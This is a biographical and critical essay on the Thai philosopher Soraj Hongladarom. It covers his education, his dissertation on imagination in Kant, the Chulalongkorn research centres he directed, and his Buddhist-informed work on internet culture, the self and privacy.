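# Soraj Hongladarom: Education, Career and Path to AI Ethics

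## Education in Bangkok and Indiana, and academic posts

Soraj Hongladarom is a Thai philosopher who writes about the ethics of technology, often from a Buddhist standpoint. He spent most of his career at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, where he was professor of philosophy and directed a research centre on science, technology and society. Rowman and Littlefield published his book *The Ethics of AI and Robotics: A Buddhist Viewpoint* in August 2020, and AsiaGlobal Online, a University of Hong Kong journal, identifies him by this book alone on its page about him. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium, which promotes cooperatively owned digital platforms, introduces him as "one of Asia's leading philosophers of technology and AI ethics", though biographies of this kind are usually generous.

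Hongladarom has worked in philosophy of technology, information ethics and bioethics. Philosophy of technology is the study of what technology is and how it changes knowledge, persons and societies. Information ethics is the study of moral questions that computers, networks and data raise, such as privacy and unequal access, and bioethics is the study of those that medicine and the life sciences raise. He brings two Buddhist doctrines to these fields. Non-self is the doctrine that a person has no fixed, independent core, and that what someone calls "I" is a changing collection of bodily and mental processes. Interdependence is the doctrine that everything, including persons, exists only through its relations to other things. Before this work, he trained in English literature and then in Kant.

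### Degrees

As an undergraduate, Hongladarom majored in English and minored in philosophy. In his *APA Member Interview* (2016) for the blog of the American Philosophical Association, he recalled spending his youth reading poetry and fiction in every language he could, and getting "hooked" on philosophy by an old introduction in his high school library. He chose philosophy over English for graduate school. He said that both require very careful reading and allow various responses to a text, and that this was what made philosophy exciting. Unlike English, he said, philosophy tries to get at truth, though a conceptual kind that depends on language and meaning, not the kind the sciences pursue. He was speaking some thirty years after the choice, so his explanation may be neater than the decision was, but it fits what he did next, a long close reading of one very difficult book.

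Khon Kaen University's file on him, *ศ.ดร.โสรัจจ์ หงศ์ลดารมภ์* (his Thai title and name), has the fullest record of his degrees: a B.A. in English with first-class honours from Chulalongkorn (1983), an M.A. in philosophy from Indiana University (1987) and a Ph.D. in philosophy from Indiana's Bloomington campus (1991). The file also shows that Khon Kaen approved him as an examiner for master's and doctoral students in January 2025.

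Sources disagree about the first of these degrees. *Prof. Dr. Soraj Hongladarom*, a profile from the International Buddhist Studies College, which later employed him, lists a B.Ed. in educational administration, also from Chulalongkorn in 1983. *Soraj Hongladarom*, an author page on the Buddhist news site Buddhistdoor Global, also lists a B.Ed. but gives no subject or year.

The evidence for the B.A. in English is much stronger than the evidence for the B.Ed. Hongladarom himself says that he started out as an English major, and the Khon Kaen file gives the same subject and adds the class of honours. The two profiles that list the B.Ed. probably amount to one piece of evidence, since the Buddhistdoor text closely follows the college's and reads like a shortened version of it. The college, as his employer, should know his degrees, and the Khon Kaen file has clerical slips. It puts the B.A.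 in a row marked "doctorate", for example, but the entry itself is specific. Both degrees are also listed with the same university and year, which makes a mistake about one degree more likely than a second degree that he never mentions.

He went abroad for graduate work, as many Thai philosophers of his time did. According to *A Brief History of Western Philosophy in Thailand*, The Siam Society's summary of a talk he gave, philosophy became a regular part of the Thai university curriculum after the Second World War, and more Thai philosophers left to study overseas. Indiana University's *Dissertations & Theses*, a list that the philosophy department reconstructed as well as it could, includes an earlier work by a Thai philosopher, Wit Wisadavet's *Sartre's and the Buddhist's Concept of Man*, from some time between 1951 and 1965. Hongladarom's dissertation is listed under 1986 to 1995, with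 his first and last names reversed. The department lists no master's thesis by him, so he may have taken the M.A. without one.

### The dissertation on Kant

Hongladarom defended his dissertation, *Imagination in Kant's Critique of Pure Reason*, on 11 January 1991. Frederick Beiser, a historian of German philosophy, directed it and chaired the committee, whose other members were Hector-Neri Castañeda, Paul Eisenberg, Karen Hanson and Brian Caraher. In his acknowledgements, Hongladarom thanks Beiser for reading several versions in a short time, and Chulalongkorn University for a scholarship that helped make his stay at Indiana possible. Thai scholarships for study abroad often require the holder to return and work, but he does not say whether his did. Wit had compared a Buddhist view with a European one, but Hongladarom's five chapters stay with Kant and his commentators, and nothing in the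 table of contents concerns Buddhism or technology.

The problem comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Suppose an elbow knocks a cup off a table and the cup breaks. Anyone watching would say that the knock made the cup fall. They see the elbow hit the cup, the cup in the air, and then the pieces on the floor, but they don't see the causation itself. Hume held that the senses supply only things next to one another and, after enough repetitions, a "constant conjunction" of knocks like this with falls like that. He thought the idea that the fall *had* to follow comes from the mind, through imagination working by habit.

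Kant agreed that sensation contains no necessary connection, and thought that habit could not supply one either, because people's habits might have been different. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) he therefore treats cause as an a priori concept, one that the mind contributes to experience rather than draws from it. He argues that without such a concept there would be no experience of objects at all. This is his "Copernican Revolution", the view that objects, so far as people can sense them, conform to the human way of perceiving. The argument can persuade only someone who accepts that people know of necessary connections. Hongladarom acknowledges this in passing when he remarks that Hume, as a sceptic about the origin of such concepts, has no problem to solve here. Hongladarom aims to interpret Kant and offers only a limited defence.

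For Kant, cause is a general concept, while the sights of the elbow and the cup are particular. He calls such particular presentations of things in space and time *intuitions*, and something has to bring them under concepts before anyone can judge that the knock made the cup fall. Hongladarom argues that only imagination does this, calling it "the sole unifying agent" in Kant's system. Imagination here means a power of combining and has little to do with fancy or make-believe. Hongladarom opens the dissertation with a note in which Kant calls it "a necessary ingredient of perception itself".

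Kant distinguishes two uses of imagination. Reproductive imagination recalls what is no longer before the senses, or connects items that arrive one after another into a single picture. By the time the cup is in pieces, the touch of the elbow is over, and a watcher who could not retain it would have only disconnected scenes. Productive imagination works at the level Kant calls transcendental, which concerns the conditions that make knowledge possible. It joins concepts to intuitions in the most general way and relates both to one consciousness, partly by producing *schemata*, rules that give an abstract concept a form in time. The schema of cause is succession according to a rule, which allows the watcher to understand the fall as a result of the knock.

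Hongladarom holds that imagination is a single power with productive and reproductive uses, and that the productive use makes the reproductive one possible. He disagrees here with earlier readers, above all Jonathan Bennett. In *Kant's Analytic*, Bennett collected passages in which Kant seems to change his mind about what imagination does. In some places it connects the senses to the understanding, the faculty of concepts; in a note to the second edition, Kant appears to identify it with the understanding. Bennett concluded that the exposition was "neurotically inept". Hongladarom replies that Kant's theory is consistent even though his terminology varies. His main test case is the threefold synthesis, Kant's account of how the mind takes up impressions, reproduces earlier ones and recognises the whole under a concept. Kant seems to call only the middle step "imagination". Hongladarom assigns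 all three steps to imagination and treats the narrower usage as a reference to its empirical task.

A drawback of the reply is that it keeps Kant consistent by supposing that he used his own key word more narrowly than his theory required. A reader who sides with Bennett could say this repairs the text more than it interprets it. In the reply's favour, Kant's own note about perception gives imagination a part in perception itself and expressly rejects the view that imagination only reproduces.

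Hongladarom agrees with Martin Heidegger that imagination is the "linchpin" of Kant's system, but objects that Heidegger attributed his own philosophy to Kant, most plainly by equating the transcendental imagination with "original time". Heidegger also took imagination to be the "common root" of sensibility (the capacity to receive intuitions) and understanding. Hongladarom is more cautious because Kant says that nobody can know this root directly. He thinks one can claim at most that imagination is the most likely candidate, if there is a common root.

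Hongladarom thinks Peter Strawson's essay "Imagination and Perception", which shaped the standard English-language view, gives an incomplete account of imagination. Strawson thought that to see something as a certain kind of thing, a person must bring to mind related perceptions he is not now having. Seeing a cup as a cup would involve some sense of how it looks from other sides. Hongladarom accepts that imagination does this but says Kant's theory goes deeper, because it also covers the combining without which there would be no cup to recognise.

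Graham Bird raises a different objection, to the idea that concepts and experience need joining at all. He compared Kant's imagination to a clutch that engages the engine of concepts with the wheels of experience, and argued that the separation between them is artificial. If concepts and experience are never separate, nothing needs to connect them. Hongladarom replies that imagination is far more active than a clutch, since it forms intuitions from sensory material and concepts from the features that things share. This reply describes a more powerful mechanism but doesn't resolve Bird's doubt about whether Kant needed one.

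Hongladarom kept asking Kant's type of question after he turned to other topics. He gave a paper called "How is Thai Philosophy Possible?" at a conference in Chiang Mai in 1996, and he published an article in Thai under the same question, *ปรัชญาไทยเป็นไปได้อย่างไร?* (2014). In the article, he complains that Thai universities teach "Thai philosophy" as a description of what Thai people think and believe. He considers philosophy a normative subject, concerned with what one ought to think, and regards description as the business of sociology or area studies. He uses the Kantian question to show that a Thai philosophy is possible in the full sense.

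### Posts

Hongladarom taught in the Faculty of Arts at Chulalongkorn. Neither the Khon Kaen file nor any of his public profiles includes the year the university appointed him. The earliest talk in Khon Kaen University's list is one he gave in Thai at Thammasat University in December 1992, on the historical contingency of the fact-value distinction. He was therefore taking part in Thai academic life within two years of his doctorate, though the conference talk does not establish that he held a post then.

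According to the International Buddhist Studies College, he taught Chulalongkorn undergraduates logic, symbolic logic, general philosophy, Greek philosophy, philosophy of language, philosophy of mind, philosophy of technology, and philosophy and literature. He taught graduate students epistemology (the theory of knowledge), modern Western philosophy, environmental ethics and a seminar on philosophical problems. Most of these are standard courses in a Western philosophy department, and only two or three touch the subjects he is known for. The college's list doesn't include Buddhist philosophy, but it may be incomplete. He also wrote Thai textbooks on two of the subjects he taught, *Symbolic Logic* (2001) and *Philosophy of Language* (2009). Khon Kaen University has a 2010 entry for each.

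He was promoted to full professor between 2006 and 2016. The Metanexus page *Soraj Hongladarom*, an undated profile from an organisation concerned with science and religion, lists him as an associate professor and director of Chulalongkorn's Center for Ethics of Science and Technology (CEST), which dates from 2006. He was a full professor by the time of his 2016 interview with the Blog of the APA. The Khon Kaen file still listed him as an associate professor in 2025, under a heading that calls him "Prof.", but this must be an old entry that nobody corrected. Thailand publishes the appointment of full professors in its Royal Gazette, so the exact date should be on record there. No profile gives even a range of years for his earlier promotion to associate professor.

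He later moved to the International Buddhist Studies College, part of Mahachulalongkornrajavidyalaya University, a Buddhist university that is separate from the similarly named Chulalongkorn. The college lists him as a lecturer, while the Platform Cooperativism Consortium lists him as a professor at the college and a research fellow at Chulalongkorn. The lecturer and professor titles may describe one job, since the college calls him "Professor Doctor" on the same page that lists him as a lecturer. He may instead have joined as a lecturer and later become a professor, but neither profile is dated.

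The date he retired from his Chulalongkorn professorship is also unpublished. He still held the chair in December 2020, when he wrote for AsiaGlobal Online. The consortium lists his last directorship as the Center for Science, Technology, and Society (CSTS), which absorbed CEST in 2021. This suggests that he stayed until at least 2021. The college's profile includes an article on non-Western AI guidelines from a 2024 journal volume, so he had probably made the move by about that year.

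Online profiles differ on his current position. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, still lists him as professor at Chulalongkorn and director of CSTS. His pages at Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine, Quartz, a business news site, and CEVAST, a research centre on values in science and technology, are older still, since they list him as director of CEST, which no longer exists as a separate centre. The A+ Alliance, a network for inclusive algorithms, calls him "Former Professor and Research Fellow" at CSTS, which leaves unclear whether the fellowship has also ended. The most plausible current account is the consortium's, which lists him as professor at the Buddhist college and research fellow at the university where he began.

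## The research centre he directed at Chulalongkorn

Chulalongkorn University established the Center for Ethics of Science and Technology (CEST) on 7 March 2006 as a research unit in its Faculty of Arts, with Hongladarom as director. In *Center for Ethics of Science and Technology*, an announcement on the centre's blog, he described its remit as bioethics, computer ethics, and the ethics of biotechnology and nanotechnology. He was still director in October 2019, when he introduced the lectures advertised in CEST's *Talk on Ethics of Broadband* (2019).

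### Members and money

CEST's *About* page describes it as a "virtual interdisciplinary center". In practice, its members kept their posts elsewhere in the university and came together for projects and events. CEST's *People* page lists eleven members. Only three were from the Faculty of Arts: two philosophers (Hongladarom and Somparn Promta, who works on Buddhism and bioethics) and a linguist. The others came from mathematics, public administration, law, psychiatry, public health, business and journalism.

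The centre was tiny. CEST's *Contact* page lists one room, a director and a secretary. When Hongladarom left for three months in Norway and Sweden in 2008, he warned on CEST's blog that he might have to shut down the web server because nobody else could maintain it. The philosophy department's secretary kept it running. In 2017, building work damaged the server and the old website went offline.

Money came project by project, mostly from Thai research funders and foreign bodies. CEST's pages give no budget, so the total is unknown.

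### Early projects

CEST's *Projects* page covers its main early research. Six of the projects show the range of subjects and funders:

| Project | Funder | Aim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LEMLIFE (2004–2005) | European Commission, under a programme for ASEAN and EU universities | To study legal, ethical and management aspects of the life sciences |
| Science in Thai Culture and Society (from 2003) | National Research Council of Thailand | To study how science and technology fit or clash with Thai life |
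| The Ethics of the Global Digital Divide | Thailand Research Fund | To examine the ethics of unequal access to information technology |
| The Role of the University in Information Technology for Development in Asia | Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), with the APEC Foundation | To find out how universities can make information technology serve development |
| Privacy: Ethical Issues in Biotechnology and Information Technology | Thailand Research Fund | To rethink privacy as the two technologies advance and merge |
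| Continuing Education for the Elderly | Thailand's National Economic and Social Advisory Council | To design a curriculum for older people |

The first two began before CEST existed, so the centre partly formalised existing work. "Science in Thai Culture and Society" is the best documented. Hongladarom's slides from a conference in September 2004 describe a three-year programme with four parts. Hongladarom, whose first degree was in English, and a colleague, Pornwipa, looked for attitudes to science in contemporary Thai novels. He studied one novel, Wimon Sainimnuan's *Amata*, and Pornwipa studied seventeen. They assumed that fiction can show what Thais believe, much as old writings show historians what people once thought.

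Somparn searched the scriptures of Theravada, the main Buddhist tradition in Thailand, for a view on human cloning and stem-cell research. Another team examined nine cases, from cloning to military technology, to find out how research could inform Thai policy. Duangkamol Chartprasert, a journalism scholar, studied how people's computer skills relate to their confidence in their own abilities. Hongladarom pointed out that hers was the only part from outside the philosophy department. She and Somparn both joined CEST, which had a much wider membership than the programme before it.

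The IDRC project had partners at Harvard, the University of Washington and two universities in Singapore. Twenty participants met in Bangkok in April 2006, seven weeks after CEST opened, and the project later put its final report online. The work on the elderly was closer to consultancy, since the advisory council hired CEST to develop the curriculum. Its four strands included older people's use of information technology and a forecast of their lives in 2027. CEST delivered a report on this work and another on a retirement-age index for government officials. Another of these grants covered privacy, and Hongladarom later wrote a book on the subject.

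### Technology for happiness

CEST's most ambitious work came from a partnership with Craig Warren Smith, a former Harvard professor of technology policy who also taught Buddhist meditation. Smith advised a laboratory at the University of Washington and became a senior fellow at CEST. He founded the Digital Divide Institute, a think tank concerned with people who lack useful access to the internet.

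In July 2007 CEST and Smith's laboratory held a colloquium for about 25 scholars and public figures, with a grant from Intel. According to CEST's report, the main question was whether Thailand could become a global hub for technologies that generate happiness. The organisers drew on the Thai king's "sufficiency economy", which recommends moderation in economic life, and the Bhutanese king's Gross National Happiness, which judges a country by more than its output. Hongladarom talked about websites whose users publish their own material, and suggested that older people might become happier by writing blogs and sharing news. Thailand's deputy prime minister, Paiboon Wattanasiritham, ended the day with proposals that included "spiritual computing", or technology that helps train the mind.

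Smith told readers of the *Bangkok Post* that the project could change the next government's technology policy. The organisers planned a design prototype, a signed agreement and a second colloquium for that November, then moved the colloquium to February 2008. Neither the prototype nor the agreement appears in CEST's published record.

The discussions did produce an idea that matters for Hongladarom's later work. At a conference on Gross National Happiness in November 2007, someone asked his panel what place the internet, which seemed to embody individualism and free choice, would have if people came to see themselves as less independent and more connected to others. In his report, Hongladarom answered that technology has no fixed character, and that people could design the internet, or another version of it, for individuals who depend on one another. This is close to the Buddhist doctrine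 of interdependence, applied to network design.

### Meaningful broadband

From 2009 the partnership turned to fast internet access. Smith called broadband "meaningful" if it was usable, affordable and empowering for people on modest incomes. CEST's *What is the Meaningful Broadband Working Group?* describes a coalition of Thailand's telecommunications regulator and five operators that together held 94 percent of the market. CEST served as its secretariat and Smith ran the work. The university and the equipment maker Nokia Siemens paid for the launch, and the regulator paid for the next stage.

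Smith (2010), in *Meaningful Broadband Report 2.0*, credits Charas Suwanwela, chairman of the university council, with bringing the initiative from Indonesia in 2008. The university then gave the job to what Smith calls "an obscure program" in the Faculty of Arts rather than to its well-known engineers. Hongladarom accepted the role on behalf of CEST, spoke for the ethical side of the project and presided over a public forum. At the working group's first meeting, in July 2009, he said that Thailand should help users choose applications that would lead them to "happiness not addiction".

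Smith's report compared two futures for Thailand, where about 3.4 percent of households had broadband in 2010. He forecast that this would rise to 17 percent by 2015 if nothing changed and to 54 percent under his plan, which he predicted would also bring faster growth and less inequality. He based the forecasts on interviews, consultants' reports and some statistical studies. The report is a draft marked "not for circulation", and at least one figure can't be right. Smith estimated that adding his plan to the government's stimulus programme would save about 400 trillion baht a year, about 280 times the programme's total cost.

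The secretariat's independence is also open to question. CEST argued that no single company's bias was likely to enter the group's work, because nearly the whole industry belonged to it. This is a fair answer to worries about favouritism among the operators, but the operators also shared interests. When the regulator prepared to auction licences for 3G, the third generation of mobile networks, Smith urged it to cut the opening price from 10 billion baht to 5 billion, a change any bidder would want. He argued that cheap licences would push companies to serve poor villages, and he wanted stiff taxes and more regulation alongside them.

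The best evidence that the project affected policy is a remark by the regulator's chairman, Prasit Prapinmongkolkarn, in August 2010. According to a Thai announcement among CEST's posts on *Ethics, Wellbeing and Meaningful Broadband*, he traced several licence conditions to the project's recommendations, including a requirement that operators cover at least 80 percent of the population within two years. The English text of his speech, *After Licensing, What?*, mentions this requirement but does not credit the project with it. Smith had publicly congratulated the regulator on the 80 percent rule, which is a little odd if his own team had proposed it. The project may well have had some influence, but the direct evidence is CEST's own summary.

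Thailand did not get its network quickly. In its invitation to an international workshop in August 2011, CEST described "an impasse where nothing is moving", though it expected a new regulator to end the deadlock. Hongladarom and Smith had also undertaken to develop an index of "meaningfulness" to help regulators, parents and designers tell good technologies from harmful ones. How to measure sufficiency and happiness was still an open question at the workshop, and CEST's listed reports include no finished index.

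The workshop's main speaker, Peter Hershock of the East-West Center in Hawaii, began from interdependence, as Hongladarom often does. According to CEST's Thai report of the workshop, he argued that wider networks and cheaper devices could not close the digital divide by themselves, because technology works only as part of a society. Universal access need not bring equality, and having many options may offer little real choice. For example, people can choose between Coke and Pepsi, but nobody promotes plain water because it makes no company rich. Smith's plan included education and public policy, but the criticism still applies because its forecasts relied heavily on getting more people connected.

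CEST made larger claims about Indonesia. It advertised a $9.4 billion partnership there to apply the model to people on low incomes, and the 2019 lecture notice mentioned a plan to deploy it to 30 million people. Neither text gives results. According to the notice, Thailand's current regulator, the NBTC, accepted Smith's model in 2007, but the NBTC did not exist then and the working group began two years later. The notice's other claims therefore need outside confirmation.

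### Conferences and publications

CEST's conferences are easier to verify than its influence on policy. It hosted the Eighth Asian Bioethics Conference in March 2007, the Third Asia-Pacific Computing and Philosophy Conference that November, and a conference on the ethics of nanotechnology in 2009. The first conference of the Asia-Pacific Society for Food and Agricultural Ethics followed in 2013. Darryl Macer and his team moved to CEST from UNESCO's Bangkok office that same year, according to CEST (2015). The centre also counts among its work a volume on food security that Hongladarom edited for Springer in 2015.

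Smaller events focused more on Buddhism. CEST's *Events and Activities* page lists 23 past events between April 2006 and September 2009, and at least 13 have an explicitly Buddhist subject, a surprising number for a centre devoted to the ethics of technology. For example, about 15 physicists, philosophers and scholars of Eastern languages met to discuss Buddhism and astrophysics, and 200 people came to a lecture by a Tibetan teacher. Hongladarom was therefore organising discussions of Buddhism and science long before he published a Buddhist ethics of AI.

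As a director, Hongladarom was good at attracting partners. With one room and a secretary, he brought in foreign grants, international conferences and colleagues from across the university for more than a decade. There is much less evidence that CEST changed Thai policy, and its members' pages do not separate work done through the centre from work they would have done anyway. CEST lists no students who trained there, so its effect on younger scholars is hard to judge. Nearly all of this record comes from CEST itself, and Hongladarom wrote much of it. The reports CEST posted include no outside evaluations, which would be stronger evidence than its event notices.

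### The change to CSTS

In February 2021, Hongladarom reported in *Announcing the New Center* that the university had approved a Center for Science, Technology, and Society (CSTS), which would incorporate CEST. He explained that the change was made because CEST's scope had grown. The new centre would study the social and cultural aspects of science and technology as well as the ethical ones. The blog took the new name in July 2021, as he noted in *Change*.

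CEST's objectives already included studying how science and technology interact with society and culture, especially in Southeast Asia, so the change was smaller than it sounds. The programme on Thai culture had done this since 2003. The Center for Science, Technology, and Society reused much of CEST's description of itself, but added law to its research subjects, widened its regional focus to the whole non-Western world, and offered services such as "ethical business planning". It also warned that governments and large companies were using AI in ways that eroded citizens' rights.

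CSTS's *Recently Completed and Ongoing Projects* page includes work on AI ethics, feminist AI and open science, and a project on religion in Southeast Asia, funded through the University of Birmingham. CSTS also held a UNESCO-linked workshop on bioethics and religion in September 2022. An undated CSTS members page lists five people, fewer than CEST's list: Hongladarom, Smith, an urban planner, an anthropologist and the philosopher Siraprapa Chavanayarn. The lawyer, psychiatrist and computing specialist from CEST's list are absent, though the page may be incomplete.

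Hongladarom also directed the new centre, at least for a time. An undated Chulalongkorn University page, *Pre-int'l conference programs*, lists him as director of CSTS. The centre's pages do not record when he stepped down. His author profile on the blog now describes him as a research fellow, but the same profile appears under old posts, so it does not show when his role changed.

It is also unclear who runs CSTS now. The members page identifies no director. Chulalongkorn University's *Center of Excellence in Science, Technology, and Society* (2024), last modified in June 2024, lists Siraprapa as the contact and gives her title as "Director of Research projects". She probably leads the centre, or did then, and Hongladarom had probably handed over by that date. But her title may cover only the projects, and neither CSTS nor the university has announced a successor on these pages. Two of the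 three works that the university chose as the centre's research highlights are Hongladarom's, and one of those came out before CSTS was founded.

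## Books and papers on the internet, the self, privacy and bioethics

Hongladarom's writing came from the same interests as the centre's projects. On PhilPeople he describes his main concern as how science and technology can become part of the "life-world" of people in developing countries, and what ethical questions this raises. He wrote first about the internet.

### The internet and Thai culture

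In the late 1990s many people worried that the internet would make the world's cultures alike. Hongladarom examined this idea by reading soc.culture.thai, a discussion group on Usenet, a network of text forums older than the web. He presented the results in 1998 at the first conference on Cultural Attitudes toward Technology and Communication and published them in *AI & Society* as *Global Culture, Local Cultures and the Internet* (1999). The American philosopher Charles Ess, who organised the conference with Fay Sudweeks, became a friend and later a co-editor.

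He chose two threads, one in which people criticised the Thai government and political leaders, and one in which they argued about whether Thai should be a language of the group, or even its only language. Hongladarom concluded that the participants were reproducing existing cultural boundaries online, while the internet added a cosmopolitan "umbrella" culture that let people from different backgrounds communicate. He called this culture thin, using the political philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between thick and thin. A thick culture has the shared history and stories that give its practices their meaning, while a thin one has only what strangers need to understand one another. For example, a Thai and a Norwegian can both object to a corrupt minister, but the Norwegian probably won't understand Thai jokes about him.

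Two threads from one newsgroup are a small sample, and Thais who used Usenet in the 1990s were not typical of Thais in general. The paper shows that the internet doesn't have to erase what is distinctive about a culture, but it can't show how often that happens. The language thread is also evidence for both sides, since nobody would need to argue for using Thai in the forum if English weren't crowding it out.

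In a sequel about the Thai web forum Pantip.com, Hongladarom added that people are always negotiating the line between global and local. He then applied this idea to time. People want to join the world and also protect their identity, and he argued in 2002 that they can do both if they let several layers of time coexist. Thai records, for example, count years in the Buddhist era, 543 ahead of the Western calendar, and Thais who use them can still catch international flights.

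In this work he argues mainly against technological determinism, the view that a technology changes every society in the same direction. He criticized it in an article on nanotechnology that he attached to *Philosophical Foundations of Privacy* (2009), his report to the Thailand Research Fund. He pointed out that the mobile phone became a status symbol in Thailand as well as a tool, and that Thai Buddhists exchange meditation advice on websites, although a determinist should expect technology to drive religion out. He accepted that technology brings other practices with it and changes the cultures that adopt it, but he argued that those cultures also influence the technology.

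He also used this argument to dispute dependency theory, which holds that poor countries stay behind because rich ones keep widening their lead. It is less convincing here, because Thais who find new uses for a phone still buy it from the companies that design it, and dependency theorists worry about design and production. His better evidence was the rapid growth of nanotechnology in China and India.

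Hongladarom thought global inequality was harmful despite local adaptation. In *Information Divide, Information Flow and Global Justice* (2007), he described a loop in which Western industries profit from information and then pay for the research that produces more of it. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he identified two unjust flows between North and South, one of biological resources and information, the other of rare manuscripts and published materials. In a 2004 paper, he had argued that the so-called information poor have a rich stock of information of their own. This is consistent with the 2007 paper, since there would be little to take from the South if it had nothing of value.

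### Floridi, Spinoza and shared norms

If cultures keep their own thick backgrounds, it is hard to see where common rules for the internet could come from. The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi offered one answer in *Global Information Ethics* (2007). Some environmental philosophers extend moral concern to all living things, and Floridi extends it further, to everything that exists, because he regards each thing as an object made up of information. He calls the whole of these objects the infosphere. In his view, an act is wrong if it causes "entropy", by which he means the destruction or impoverishment of such objects, not the entropy of physics. Burning the only copy of a manuscript would be an example. Floridi thinks cultures already share a basis for ethics because they all share the infosphere.

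Hongladarom replied to Floridi in *Floridi and Spinoza on Global Information Ethics* (2008), a largely sympathetic paper that raises some awkward questions. If enriching the infosphere is good, he argues, the huge recent increase in data should have made the world much better, and a god could improve it further by adding new matter to the universe. Floridi's test may also fail to settle real disputes. For example, Europeans tend to defend privacy as a right, while Americans tend to defend it for its benefits, and the infosphere might be equally rich under either policy.

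Hongladarom drew on Baruch Spinoza, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that everything is part of a single substance, which he called God or Nature. Spinoza defined good as what people know will help them approach the "model of human nature" they set for themselves. His example was music, which is good for someone melancholy, bad for someone in mourning, and neither for someone deaf. By this standard, accumulating data is good only if it helps people live better.

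Hongladarom also uses Spinoza's idea of a single substance to explain cultural difference. No finite mind can describe the whole of reality, so cultures describe it differently, according to their needs, and adjust their descriptions when they meet. Drawing on work by Ess and Lü Yao-huai, he gives the example of privacy in China. The older Chinese term meant something like "shameful secret". As China opened to the world, people coined a new term closer to the Western idea, without replacing the rest of their ethics.

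Spinoza solves the problem of quantity, but he puts human beings at the centre of ethics, which Floridi wanted to avoid. Hongladarom admits that Spinoza's standard is "rather anthropocentric" but replies that a model human being could also care for the environment. He is not quite consistent about the standard. In one passage he says that Spinoza defines good by the human model, not by the whole of Substance. In another he says that a good act is one that helps Substance flourish, which brings back the problem of quantity. For the dispute between Europe and America he recommends rational discussion, which is sensible, but people can follow this advice without believing in a single substance.

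In the paper, Hongladarom thanks Paul Eisenberg, later a member of his dissertation committee, for a 1987 course on Spinoza that started a lifelong interest. Unlike Eisenberg, he thinks Spinoza was an ethical naturalist, someone who holds that words like "good" describe natural properties.

Work of this kind belongs to intercultural ethics, which looks for norms that people of different cultures can share and justify from their own traditions. Ess calls his version *pros hen* pluralism, from the Greek for "toward one". On this view, cultures interpret a norm differently, but their interpretations point to the same thing. In a 2021 paper on Ess, Hongladarom treats such agreement as contingent. Information technology makes it hard for any group to stay isolated, so people who disagree have to keep trying to persuade one another. This need for persuasion is a more modest basis for shared norms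 than Spinoza's God and probably a sturdier one, though it does not guarantee agreement.

### The self on social media

*The Online Self* (2016) grew out of the workshop "Who Am I Online?", which Ess and Floridi held near Aarhus, Denmark, in May 2010. Hongladarom gave a Buddhist answer to that question at the workshop. In the book, he says that Buddhist philosophy must "stand or fall on its own merit", and he offers arguments meant to persuade readers who are not Buddhists.

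He argues that a self is composite, and that no single thought or memory is the self, just as no single cow is a herd. Part of his evidence comes from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's discussion of an experiment in which a person's real hand is hidden and a rubber one lies in view. The person comes to feel a feather stroking the rubber hand. Hongladarom reasons that if the brain can treat a rubber hand as part of the body, it also constructs the sense of being one unified self. That sense arises when someone reflects on various thoughts and takes them to have a single thinker.

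He finds a parallel on Facebook. Posts without names would be like thoughts without a thinker, so the site attaches a name and a picture to each one. But a label does not explain what makes a hundred posts the work of one person. For people offline, the English philosopher John Locke held that someone is the same person as a child if he remembers the child's experiences. Bishop Joseph Butler objected that this is circular, because a memory counts as his own only if he was that child. Hongladarom concludes that identity needs support from outside a person's awareness, such as a birth certificate or a mother's testimony. Similarly, one might tie a post from 2009 to the person online in 2014 by checking whether it fits what happened at the time.

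The extended-self view builds on a 1998 paper by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that tools can be part of a mind. A phone that stores numbers and gives directions home, for example, does work that a brain would otherwise do. Hongladarom extends this argument to the self. On his view, an online profile is a real part of its owner, made of posts and photographs as other parts are made of habits and memories. He also considers the offline self equally an extension of the online one, because he thinks the two worlds are merging.

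Philosophers who follow Maurice Merleau-Ponty object that a self needs a body to perceive anything. Hongladarom can accept much of this, since a self that extends beyond the skin still has a body. The birth certificate is a bigger difficulty, because it helps others find out who someone is, but a man who loses his in a fire is still the same person. Hongladarom could answer that the self has no fixed core, so being the same person consists only of connections like these, including recognition by other people. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on something very like the Buddhist doctrine of non-self, and a reader who rejects that doctrine has little reason to accept it.

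In an earlier paper, which PhilPeople lists under 2013, he imagined computers linking people so closely that each had direct access to the others' thoughts and feelings. He called this "direct empathy", though many people would call it an invasion of privacy.

### Privacy without a fixed self

In *Privacy rights and protection* (2005), Krisana Kitiyadisai described a legal right to privacy as new to Thailand, which still had no privacy law. Meanwhile, the government was introducing identity cards with chips. Hongladarom worried that a card might one day hold health records, which officials or insurers could use to discriminate. He worked out a response in his 2009 report and, after what he called a "long hiatus" for other duties, developed it in *A Buddhist Theory of Privacy* (2016).

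The usual defence of privacy is that individuals have autonomy and dignity, and therefore a right to control information about themselves. Buddhists seem unable to use this defence, because they deny that there is a fixed self to hold the right. Hongladarom answers with the doctrine of two truths, which he takes from the Indian Buddhist philosopher Nagarjuna. Conventional truth covers ordinary life and language, and ultimate truth is what remains after analysis. When Hongladarom writes that he weighs 76 kilograms, "I" refers to his body and the sentence is conventionally true. He denies only that there is a further "I" that stays the same while his weight and thoughts change. Persons therefore exist in the conventional sense, and they can have privacy in that sense too.

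This explains how privacy is possible. Hongladarom argues for respecting it on pragmatic grounds, because democracy needs citizens who can think and talk freely, and a government that reads their email gains an unfair power over them. In an interview with Tricycle (2021), he called privacy a "skillful means", the Buddhist term for fitting a teaching to the student. Hongladarom, who wrote his dissertation on Kant, said that a defence based on Kant's idea of autonomy sounds foreign to Thais, and that people do not take ethical practices to heart if the beliefs behind them are foreign. In a 2008 handbook chapter, he had also tried to justify privacy on grounds that any culture could accept, and deliberately relied little on Asian traditions.

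The theory shows that non-self and privacy are compatible, since nobody needs a permanent core to suffer from a leaked medical record. But it doesn't fully explain why privacy matters. It offers little to people whose rulers reject democracy, and Thailand was under military rule when the book came out. Democracy is also hardly more native to Thailand than autonomy, so it is unclear why Thais should find it a more familiar reason to value privacy. And some intrusions do no political damage, such as when a man reads his neighbour's diary and never tells anyone. Hongladarom could say that the man lacks compassion, as he says of employers who spy on their staff, but then his objection would rest on compassion instead of democracy.

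Hongladarom himself also considers the objection that, if privacy is only a tool, a government may set it aside when another tool works better. He replies that the distinction between instrumental and intrinsic value is a mental construction. But he says the same of privacy and still expects governments to respect it, so the distinction can also matter in practice.

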